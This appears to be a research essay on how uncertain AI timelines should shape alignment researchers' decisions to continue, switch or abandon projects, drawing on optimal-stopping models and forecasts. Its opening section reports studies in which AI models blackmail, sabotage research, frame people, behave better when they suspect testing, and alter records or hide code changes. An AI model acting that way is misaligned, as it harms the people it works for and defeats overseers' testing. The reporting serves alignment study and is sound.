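The commenter's complaint that people had hardly tried near-term approaches is out of date. Companies now use many of them on their main models, and there is a good deal of evidence about the results.

Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI system puts the model under test into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. A second system judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike calls it the best measure available, though a very imperfect one.

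One problem is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training data that had encouraged this suspicion, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Leike concludes that suspicion explains only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic, but doesn't claim to know whether the same is true at the other companies.

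*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which training methods produce such improvements. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time when given opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in pursuit of a goal. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

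Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in broader audits. Training on quite different examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, did as well on the tests with 28 times less data and did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

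Leike writes that this kind of misbehaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 reached that score by training on scenarios resembling the tests. They also report that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The later models are better evidence that known methods work, because Anthropic didn't train them on those scenarios.

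Good methods also need to preserve enough of a model's ability for companies to adopt them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied changes to what a model reads about AI in its earliest stage of training. The changes improved the model's alignment but lowered its scores on tests of ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. That is a modest loss, though perhaps not a trivial one for companies in close competition.

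Other experiments found that known methods can hide a problem or make it worse. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it to write insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the instructions put it in a coding setting, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The repair had helped a great deal, but the standard test would have missed the remaining misalignment.

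*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on 602 training runs with a method that rewards a model for being consistent. The method can entrench bad behaviour that a model already has. The spread of the effects was often larger than their average, so for some methods and models a may be negative, in which case a researcher would do better not to pursue them.

Progress on one set of tests has also not eliminated other failures. After its newer models had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic found AI agents in later simulations altering records and hiding changes to code.

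Together, these experiments show that known methods change how current models behave, and that the best of them work in situations quite unlike the training examples. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", although his essay is called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two opinions are consistent because people can still understand current models.

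Leike expects many current methods to fail in the same way once people can't follow what models do. Training would then be like improving a score on a test that nobody can read or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise hard, fuzzy tasks, and he says it made little progress. A pessimist can therefore accept every result from current models and still expect *a* to be close to zero for the systems that matter most.

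A researcher also has to estimate what one more person would add. If Anthropic would find the same training method next month anyway, a is small even though the method works. Looking for failures that the standard tests miss is likely to add more. It also produces evidence within months about how hard alignment is, which the long shot may not do for years.

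## Whether time pressure makes a researcher quit sooner or later

If a researcher can switch at any moment to a known approach that produces steady progress, shorter timelines mean quitting a doubtful idea sooner. But a researcher who would first have to look for a new idea should often stay with the current one longer when timelines are short.

One equation covers both cases. Suppose a success is worth 1 and quitting is worth v. Let λ again be the yearly rate at which a good idea succeeds, and r the discount rate. At a belief of p, further work gains pλ(1 − v) a year and costs rv a year by delaying the alternative, so the researcher should quit at the belief

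p* = rv / (λ(1 − v)).

If v stays the same, raising r raises p*, so the researcher quits sooner. But if v is the value of a project the researcher has yet to find, raising r also lowers v. If v falls far enough, the researcher quits later.

### When the next idea takes time to find

*When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) studies this second case. A firm works on a project that may be impossible. If it is possible, success comes at a constant average rate, with no sign beforehand of how close it is. The firm can drop the project at any time, but then it has to search for another, and new projects turn up at a constant average rate. McCardle and colleagues prove that the higher the discount rate, the longer the firm should work on a project before giving up.

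The risky idea from the bandit example shows the size of the effect. The researcher starts out 40% confident that it is good, and a good idea takes two years on average to succeed. Suppose finding another idea takes a year on average, the next idea is just as promising, and the researcher needs only one success. The last column of the table gives the quitting time if the researcher instead has a ready alternative worth a quarter of a success.

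| Median arrival | Value of a fresh search | Years before quitting, if the researcher must search | Years before quitting, if the alternative is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.80 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 10 years | 0.57 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 years | 0.28 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0 |

Shortening the median timeline from thirty years to one makes a researcher who must search for an alternative stay on a project about five months longer. If an alternative is ready, the same change cuts the time on the project from seven and a half years to zero, so the researcher never starts.

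Searching costs time at the beginning, when no success is possible. It pays off later, because a fresh idea is more promising than one that has already gone two years without a success. Discounting shrinks the later gain and leaves the initial cost as it was, so an impatient researcher should search less often and give each idea longer. If a search takes b years on average and p is the starting belief, the best quitting time T satisfies

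(1 − p) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) (e^(λ(T−t)) − 1) dt = b.

The left side is the advantage of a fresh idea over the old one, measured in years of searching. A higher r makes this advantage smaller, so the researcher has to work longer on the old idea before the advantage is again large enough to justify a search.

The starting belief appears in this equation only as 1 − p, which changes little while p is small. With a three-year median, the researcher should spend 1.9 years on an idea with a 5% chance of being good, 2.4 years on one with a 50% chance, and 4.5 years on one with a 90% chance. In *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a summary for managers in INSEAD Knowledge, McCardle and colleagues also report that the best stopping time hardly depends on the chance of success as long as that chance is below about 50%. They write that researchers need to know how fast they find new projects and how fast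 they usually finish them.

Surprisingly, the researcher in this model has little reason to drop a 5% idea quickly, because the replacement would be another 5% idea. A low chance of success lowers the value of both the current project and its replacement. The starting belief matters a great deal if the researcher instead has a ready alternative worth a quarter of a success. Under the same three-year median, the researcher should then never start on the 5% idea but should give the 50% idea 3.4 years.

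Search speed affects the quitting time much more than the timeline does. If a search takes three months instead of a year, the quitting time under a three-year median timeline falls from 2.3 years to 1.2.

According to a general theorem in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, a more patient person stops later in virtually any stopping problem, even if stopping brings its own payoff. This seems to contradict McCardle and colleagues, but the two results are compatible if the theorem compares people who would receive the same payoff on stopping. In the search model, the payoff is another uncertain project, which is worth less to an impatient researcher.

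New ideas can also take effort instead of time. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, considers a researcher who can think of a new approach at once by spending a fixed amount of effort. As the discount rate rises from zero, the time spent on each approach first falls, then rises. If the effort is equivalent to 5% of the value of a success, the researcher in the example above should give each idea 3.3 years under a thirty-year median, 2.0 years under a three-year median and 2.4 years under a six-month median. A very patient researcher has little reason to spend effort on succeeding earlier, so some pressure encourages new ideas. Under extreme pressure, the researcher has more reason to put off that effort. Wu contrasts this with an earlier model by Sadler, in which a new approach takes only time and the time spent on each approach always rises with the discount rate, as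 it does for McCardle and colleagues.

### Projects with several uncertain parts

Some researchers who quit would have no particular project to turn to and would only save the cost of the work. *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary draft by Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026), shows that in this case the discount rate has no effect on when to quit a project with one uncertain part. The researcher should stop when the expected reward from the next day's work falls below its cost, and discounting affects both equally.

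Most of the draft is about projects that are valuable only if every part succeeds, where any part may be impossible. For these, the timeline matters again. Suppose a project has two parts, each with a 50% chance of being possible and each taking a year on average if it is. The finished project is worth as much as ten years of the researcher's work. Once one part is done, the researcher should give the other 2.2 years before quitting, whatever the timeline. But finishing the first part only gives the researcher a chance to attempt the second, and that chance is worth less when timelines are short. The researcher should give the first part about seven months if the median AI timeline is thirty years, five months if it is three years, and less than two weeks if it is one year.

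When the early steps of an alignment project are useful only because they make later steps possible, time pressure makes a researcher quit sooner, even if they have nothing else to do. A researcher who has already solved the main difficulties has much less reason to react to a change in timelines.

Smirnov and colleagues also prove that, when the researcher is unsure whether each part is possible, they should work on one part until it succeeds or the whole project looks hopeless. Switching to the other part after a run of failures is a mistake, because those failures have made the whole project less promising.

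The title comes from a story told at Google's research laboratory X about a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. The usual moral is to train the monkey first, since the pedestal is useless without it, but that order isn't always best. If each part allows only one attempt, the researcher should begin with the part that has the higher chance of failure per month of work. Suppose a theoretical question would take twelve months and has a 30% chance of success, while a test of whether the method could run on a real model would take one month and has a 90% chance of success. The test should come first, because its chance of failure is 10% per month, compared with about 6% for the theory.

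### A creative route and a diligent one

The appeal of a slow alternative changes as a deadline approaches. *Aspiration, Inspiration and Perspiration* (Schneider and Wolf, 2019) models a researcher with two ways to solve a problem before a fixed date. The creative route needs one success but may be impossible. The diligent route always works eventually but needs two successes in a row. The researcher can switch routes at any time, and the effort of working counts against the reward for solving the problem.

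Suppose that successes come once a year on average and that the creative route has a 50% chance of being possible. With three years left, a researcher who sticks to one route has a 0.80 chance of solving the problem by the diligent route and 0.48 by the creative one. With one year left, the chances are 0.26 and 0.32. The diligent route's chance falls more because that route needs two successes, which are unlikely to both come within a year.

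A researcher who can switch does slightly better by starting on the diligent route and moving to the creative one if the first success hasn't come in time. The best time to switch is when the chance of completing one more step before the deadline has fallen to the probability the researcher gives to the creative route being workable, which in this example happens with about eight months left. Switching then raises the chance of a solution from 0.80 to 0.81 for a researcher who starts three years before the deadline, and from 0.32 to 0.34 for one who starts a year before it. Schneider and Wolf call the late gamble a "Hail Mary", after the long pass a losing team throws at the end of an American football game.

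When the deadline is far away, an optimistic researcher should start with the creative route as well, but for a different reason. The diligent route will almost certainly work eventually, but it takes two years of effort on average. Trying the creative route for a short time d takes d years and has probability pd of saving those two years, so it is worthwhile as long as the researcher's confidence p in that route is above one half. A researcher who starts out 70% confident should try the creative route for about ten months, with a 40% chance of success, and then switch to the diligent route. If the deadline gets close and the diligent route has produced nothing, the researcher should return to the creative route.

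Time pressure can push a researcher either way. As the deadline approaches, the researcher first has more reason to abandon a risky idea, then more reason to return to it.

The case for the late gamble rests on the assumption that half a diligent solution is worth nothing. With one year left, there is a 37% chance of completing exactly one of the two steps. If that partial result is worth more than 14% of a full solution, a researcher who must choose one route should still take the diligent one. Many partial alignment results are probably worth more than that, since a half-built monitoring system may catch something and other people or AI systems may be able to complete it.

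A constant hazard produces no late gamble, because the expected remaining time never shrinks. It still makes the risky idea more attractive when the alternative is slow. With the diligent route as the alternative, the cut-off is p* = 1/(2 + h), where h is the hazard rate. A researcher who begins at 50% should leave the creative route almost at once under a thirty-year median, after two and a half months under a three-year median, and after about six months under a one-year median.

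### Returning to the first idea

*On risk and time pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2023) develops Schneider and Wolf's paper further under new terms. Wolf had since taken the name Carnehl. In the new version, a person can either "do" (work on a risky first idea) or "think" (look for an alternative). A new alternative still takes time to turn into a solution. The main example is an entrepreneur who has to reach a target before the money runs out and may launch the first product at once or do customer research that could lead to a better one.

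The best plan has at most three phases. The entrepreneur works on the first idea, then looks for alternatives, then returns to the first idea if none has turned up and little time is left. The best plan can also skip the first phase or the first two. Under the model's main assumptions, an entrepreneur who stops looking for alternatives should not start again, because a new idea becomes less useful as time passes.

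Carnehl and Schneider use the model to explain false starts, in which a new company rushes out its first idea and looks for alternatives too late. Starting with the first idea lowers the chance of success but saves work if the idea turns out to be good. For example, a researcher might have three years left and a first idea that is 70% likely to be good. If succeeding with a good idea, finding an alternative and completing an alternative each take a year on average, the best plan for solving the problem in time is to look for alternatives for 1.8 years and then, if none has appeared, work on the first idea for the remaining 1.2. This plan succeeds 83% of the time. Moving half a year of work on the first idea to the beginning lowers the chance of success to 81% and saves about six weeks of work on average.

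Saving six weeks may be worth losing two percentage points if the researcher has other useful things to do. It probably isn't for a researcher who thinks this problem matters far more than any other, who should therefore search for alternatives first. A nearer deadline can also be a reason to search first, since it leaves too little time for a false start.

Researchers return to the first idea only if they notice that the search has failed. Carnehl and Schneider also consider a person who can't tell whether thinking has produced anything until it yields a full solution. Such a person never goes back, because the longer they think without a solution, the closer they seem to be to one. If discovering and completing an alternative each take a year on average, someone who has thought for t years without a solution should believe with probability t/(1 + t) that they have already made the discovery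 without recognising it. After two years, that probability is 67%, and it keeps rising.

This version is close to theoretical alignment research, where experts often disagree about whether a result is progress. But it assumes that the research direction is certain to produce discoveries at a known rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the direction can't produce anything. The probability of a hidden discovery then peaks at 22% after about fifteen months and falls from then on, to only 19% after two years. A theorist who feels that a breakthrough must be near because the work has taken so long is assuming that the direction is sound, which is usually what is in doubt.

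### When failure may mean a hard problem

In Wu's main model, which has no deadline, researchers return to old ideas. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. A valid approach takes longer to succeed if the problem is hard. When an approach produces nothing, the researcher can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes half a year on average if the problem is easy and a year if it is hard. The discount rate is 1 a year, which is equivalent to a constant hazard with a median of about eight months. The researcher should work on one approach for 1.06 years and then on a second for the same time. If neither has succeeded by then, the researcher should divide the effort between the two for about seven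 weeks before trying a third.

After the first approach fails, the researcher gives it a 41% chance of being valid and raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 60%. When a second approach also fails, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The first failure is then weaker evidence against the first approach, whose chance of being valid rises back to 43%. Success with it is likely to take longer than the researcher had hoped, so its prospects for the next month are still slightly worse than before the second failure. But the prospects of a completely new approach have worsened more, and finding one also takes effort.

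If the difficulty were known, the researcher would never go back to an abandoned approach. When the difficulty is unknown, the time the researcher should give each approach before starting another also grows with every failure. If a hard problem is still solvable, the researcher should always try a new approach eventually. If "hard" means impossible, the researcher should stop looking for new approaches after a certain number.

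Alignment fits this description well, because researchers disagree about how hard it is. A researcher who shelved an agenda in 2022 may have good reason to return to it after several other agendas have also failed, even if nobody has found new evidence for it. But Wu assumes that approaches start out equally promising and don't change while nobody works on them. An alignment method designed for one kind of model may be useless for the next, and better AI tools may make another old idea much easier to test. These changes can easily matter more than a rise from 41% to 43%.

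### What an alignment researcher would turn to

Most alignment researchers could either move to a known approach, such as monitoring or testing current models, or look for another idea of the kind they already work on. It makes sense to compare the current project with whichever alternative is worth more, and the timeline affects which one that is.

With the numbers from the search example, and known work worth a quarter of a success, a researcher who drops an idea should look for a new one if the median timeline is above about 2.6 years, and switch to known work if it is shorter. As the median shortens towards 2.6 years, the researcher should give each idea slightly longer, up to 2.3 years. Once the median is below 2.6 years, the time to give each idea falls quickly, and under about fourteen months the researcher shouldn't start on the risky idea at all.

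The researcher who is two years in and whose belief in the idea has fallen to 20% should therefore switch to known work now if the median timeline is below about 2.3 years. With a longer median, the researcher should continue for another two or three months and then look for a new idea. These thresholds depend heavily on what the researcher can contribute elsewhere, so two people with the same timeline and the same doubts about their project can reasonably make opposite choices. For example, a mathematician whose known work would be worth only a tenth of a success should prefer searching for a new idea, and should stay longer with each idea as timelines shorten, down to a one-year median.

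The search model also assumes that the next idea will start out as good as the present one did. Researchers usually begin with their best idea, so the next may be worse, which is a reason to stay longer. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reasonable first ideas, which suggests that AI may make ideas faster to find. If AI can supply a worthwhile new direction in weeks, a researcher who would otherwise have spent a year searching should give up on the present idea sooner.

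Whether to plan for a late return to a risky idea depends on how the chance of the deadline arriving changes over time. The deadline models assume a known date, which nobody working on alignment has. Carnehl and Schneider say that their three phases still occur if the date is random, provided the deadline becomes more likely to arrive as time passes. The phases do not occur if the hazard is constant, so a researcher who has left an idea and learned nothing new should not return to it merely because another year has passed.

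## How uncertainty about timelines changes the calculation

Nobody knows the hazard rate for transformative AI, so a year without it is some evidence that the rate is low. That evidence can give a researcher a reason to return to a dropped idea. If the rate were constant and known, a year without transformative AI would give no such reason.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. Its November estimate of a 35–65% chance before 2028 implies a hazard rate of 38% to 92% a year. The group shortened its timelines mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. Their methods for estimating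 when AI could replace all of a company's human AI researchers still produce different dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the short forecasts rest on the wrong data. In records from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than it does on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both trends may be real, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Naam's data come from messier work.

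Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is longer. Before METR's report, he gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and 50% by March 2031, according to the newsletter Multiplier. The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is longer and much wider.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
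| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

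The milestone that matters to a researcher is the one after which their result stops being useful. A tool for monitoring AI research agents has to exist before companies hand their research over to those agents. A theory of how to align much more capable systems may still be useful for some time after that.

The AI Futures Project's numbers also need adjusting before they can serve as a survival curve. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies might slow development, the hazard rate should be lower than these forecasts imply.

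### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should stop arguing about whether timelines are short or long and adopt broad ones, with probability spread over many years. Well-informed experts disagree, and a narrow forecast implies that most of them have almost no chance of being right. Many of them have broad forecasts themselves, even when they are famous for a single date.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, made before the November update, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. From this forecast, Ord gets a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later.

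These figures convert into hazard rates. The current term had about 2.8 years left, and the chance that such AI would not arrive in that time was 72%, so the hazard rate is −ln(0.72)/2.8, or 12% a year. For the next term, the 35% must be subtracted from the remaining 72%.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if AI has not arrived before | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the current term | 28% | 28% | 12% a year |
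| Next term | 35% | 49% | 17% a year |
| The term after | 13% | 35% | 11% a year |

No single discount rate fits this forecast. A constant hazard rate with a four-year median would give a 15% chance of arrival after the third term, compared with Kokotajlo's 24%. Ord's own forecast has the same shape but lower rates. He gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years, 20% within five and 50% within twelve, and a 10% chance that it still hasn't happened after a hundred. This implies a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year at first, which rises to about 7% and then averages 2% after 2038.

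On these numbers, the discount for a slow project is modest. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now calculates that the chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. A ten-year project would keep a little under 60% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

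He also points out that the later advanced AI arrives, the more the world will have changed by then. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and nine years from now the leading companies and the core technology may both have changed. Work that depends on the details of today's models therefore loses value on long timelines, even though there is plenty of time to finish it.

A common mistake is to treat the median date as a deadline. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post from April 2025, describes people who give up projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and find something worse. It recommends counting everything a project might achieve, both before and after the median date.

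A broad forecast doesn't always justify slow work, though. A five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast, but it would keep only 15% if the hazard rate stayed at the 38% a year implied by the lower end of the November estimates. The project's value depends on how much of the probability lies after its finishing date. Ord's argument from disagreement gives some reason to put much of it there, but that argument is weaker if the forecasters with long timelines haven't yet seen the newest evidence.

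### A discount rate that falls with time

Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two possibilities. In the fast case the hazard rate is 50% a year, and in the slow case it is 5%. The probability that AI has not arrived by time t is the average of the two survival curves:

S(t) = ½e^(−0.5t) + ½e^(−0.05t).

The researcher needs to average the weights that the two rates give a result, rather than average the rates themselves and discount everything at 27.5%. The average weight falls more slowly as time goes on. The average discount rate over the first t years is −ln S(t)/t.

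| Years from now | Chance that AI has not arrived | Average discount rate up to then | Chance of the slow case if AI has not arrived | Hazard rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 50% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 78% | 25% | 61% | 23% |
| 3 | 54% | 20% | 79% | 14% |
| 5 | 43% | 17% | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | 31% | 12% | 99% | 5.5% |

A result ten years away has value only if AI takes more than ten years to arrive, and nearly all futures in which it takes that long belong to the slow case. The right discount rate for distant results is therefore close to 5%, even for someone who thinks the fast and slow cases are equally likely.

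The same thing happens whenever the hazard rate is constant but unknown. At any moment, the effective hazard is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their current probabilities. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rate under those probabilities, so the more uncertain the researcher is, the faster it falls. It approaches the lowest rate the researcher considers possible. Sozou showed in 1998 that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight on a result at time t is 1/(1 + kt), a curve psychologists call hyperbolic.

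The hazard rate in a real forecast doesn't always fall from the start. If AI speeds up AI research, the true hazard rate rises as AI improves, and this can outweigh the evidence from a quiet year. That is probably why Kokotajlo's rate rose before it fell. Brendan Halstead, one of his co-authors, gave a 60% chance in August that AI able to replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive by January 2030, and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. This works out to a hazard rate of about 27% a year up to 2030 and 14% a year for the five years after that.

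### The long shot when the hazard is unknown

If the two rates are equally likely, the median time to arrival is 3.6 years. In a single choice between the one-stage quick project and the five-stage long shot, the quick project is worth 0.81 and the long shot is worth 1.37. If the researcher treated the median as a deadline, the quick project would be worth more, at 0.97 compared with 0.88 for the long shot. About 86% of the long shot's chance of success comes from the slow case.

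If quick results can be repeated and their value adds up, the long shot would have to be worth 13.2 of them if the fast case were certain and 5.5 if the slow case were certain. If the two cases are equally likely, it has to be worth 6.6. This is much closer to the slow figure because neither plan achieves much before AI arrives in the fast case.

However, that figure assumes the researcher either starts the long shot now or never starts it. The researcher could also do quick projects first and start the long shot later if AI still hasn't arrived. This produces some results while they are still useful in the fast case, and a delay of a year or two does the long shot little harm in the slow case.

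| Worth of the long shot, in quick results | When to start it, if AI has not arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 | Now |
| 8 | After 2.0 years |
| 7 | After 3.5 years |
| 6 | After 6.4 years |
| 5 | Never |

If the hazard rate were known and constant, there would be no reason to wait, since a long shot worth starting in two years would be worth starting today. Even in this example, waiting gains little: for a long shot worth 8, the total expected value is 11.75 quick results if the researcher waits two years, 11.63 if they start now and 11.0 if they never start. A researcher who has already completed some stages has even less reason to interrupt the work.

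A doubtful idea can also be worth a second try. In the bandit example, the researcher has worked on the risky idea for two years and now thinks it is 20% likely to be good. If known work is always available, they are choosing between working on the idea now and working on it a little later, so they should compare their belief with the cut-off for the current hazard rate. If the two possible rates are equally likely today, that cut-off is 15%. The researcher should continue for about eleven months, until their belief and the cut-off meet at just under 14%.

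If the hazard were known, the researcher would then leave the idea for good. When the hazard is uncertain, the cut-off keeps falling as long as AI doesn't arrive, and reaches 10% after three years. The researcher should therefore return to the idea and spend about a third of their time on it over the next two years. (Someone who dislikes dividing their week could instead work on it full-time for eight months near the end of that period, and would lose little by doing so.) The idea deserves more work because the researcher now expects to have longer to use a success, not because the idea itself has changed.

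Other evidence can easily outweigh a few years without transformative AI. After three such years, the slow case has a probability of 79%, but a single report that is four times as likely in the fast case would bring the odds back to about even. METR's report had this kind of effect on the AI Futures Project. Campbell and colleagues, who allow for many kinds of random deadline, can't guarantee in general that the standard for stopping moves in only one direction. A researcher who drops a project should write down the forecast that justified the decision, so that they can repeat the calculation when the forecast changes. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without transformative AI.

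### When an early arrival counts for more

In the calculation so far, a result is worth the same whenever AI arrives, provided it is ready in time. But it may be worth more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each contribution adds more. The risk of a catastrophe may also be higher, so there is more of it to remove. Multiplier, drawing on Greenblatt, adds that people can target their work better on short timelines, since they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter.

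The newsletter illustrates this with numbers, starting from Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then triples the weight on the years before 2029 and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling to total 100%, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. In the newsletter's example, a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective is worthwhile before the multipliers are applied but not after. The author took the multipliers from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong.

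Similar multipliers reverse the choice between the quick project and the long shot. Suppose a result counts three times as much if AI arrives within two years, and a third as much if it arrives after ten. With the same even odds on the two hazard rates, the quick project is worth 0.97 and the long shot 0.78. Neither multiplier reverses the choice by itself. If late arrivals kept their full weight, early arrivals would have to count more than 4.2 times as much for the quick project to be worth more.

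A researcher should therefore ask whether the late multiplier applies to their project, since it depends on many more people working on the problem by then. That is plausible for testing commercial models, because companies have their own reasons to pay for that testing, but less plausible for an obscure theoretical question that nobody else intends to study.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) responds to the argument for focusing on early arrival. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates give people more time to build money, skills and understanding. The note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, at 10–25% a year.

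The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover, and that value may depend on the date. Two of the contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated it by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and then avoiding serious mistakes in how people reflect on their values and reconcile them.

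| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will differ about fivefold on the value for 2027, but only the ratios between dates matter here. Mia values the future 29% more if the date is 2035 instead of 2027, and Will 54% more. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both thought that a very early arrival made extreme concentration of power more likely, and that a very late one gave authoritarian states more influence.

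Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start today probably meet that threshold and should focus on the earlier dates. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. On a longer timeline they could support new organisations and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour, so Forethought suggests they focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, it tentatively favours dates such as 2045, since a takeover is less likely by default on longer timelines. The contributors stress that these judgements are rough, and say that if they had done the same exercise on another day, they might have put the highest value on the early date.

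These estimates lower the early multiplier in the example from 3 to about 2, and the late one from a third to about a fifth or a sixth. The quick project still comes out ahead, 0.74 versus 0.66 on Will's figures and 0.80 versus 0.63 on Mia's. The reply is a good reason for a funder to plan for the 2030s, but it does little to support a researcher's ten-year project.

### Multiplying credence by impact

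In 2023 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, suggested a simpler way to combine these judgements. The researcher writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each year, they write the plan they would follow if they were certain of that date, and estimate how much the plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's estimated reduction by the probability of its year, and work on the plan with the highest result.

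The three years are only defaults, and each can stand for a range of dates. If the two hazard rates are equally likely, the chance that AI arrives is 46% within three years, 23% between three and ten years, and 31% after that. Suppose the researcher can build monitoring for current models, pursue the long shot, or found a new research field. The invented impacts below are reductions in the chance of catastrophe, in hundredths of a percentage point.

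| Plan | Impact if 2027 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Product for the plan's own year | Total over all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Long shot | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| New field | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

A plan made for 2032 can still help if AI arrives in 2042, and the long shot has the highest total once the researcher counts its impact in every year. A researcher who follows the exercise literally would miss this and choose the new field. Filling in the whole row takes a few more minutes and avoids this error.

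The exercise also leaves out the value of learning and flexibility. Someone who is certain of a date has no use for evidence about it, so none of the three plans will include an easy test of whether timelines are short. A plan that the researcher can abandon after six months is worth more than its row shows, because they would abandon it only if something better had turned up. The impact estimates already include any extra value of acting early, so a separate multiplier for neglect would count that value twice.

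### A deadline that people can move

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

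The effect on the arrival date is probably much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. With a median timeline of one year, a three-day delay raises the long shot's chance of success by less than 1% in relative terms, and even a six-week delay would raise it by about 8%.

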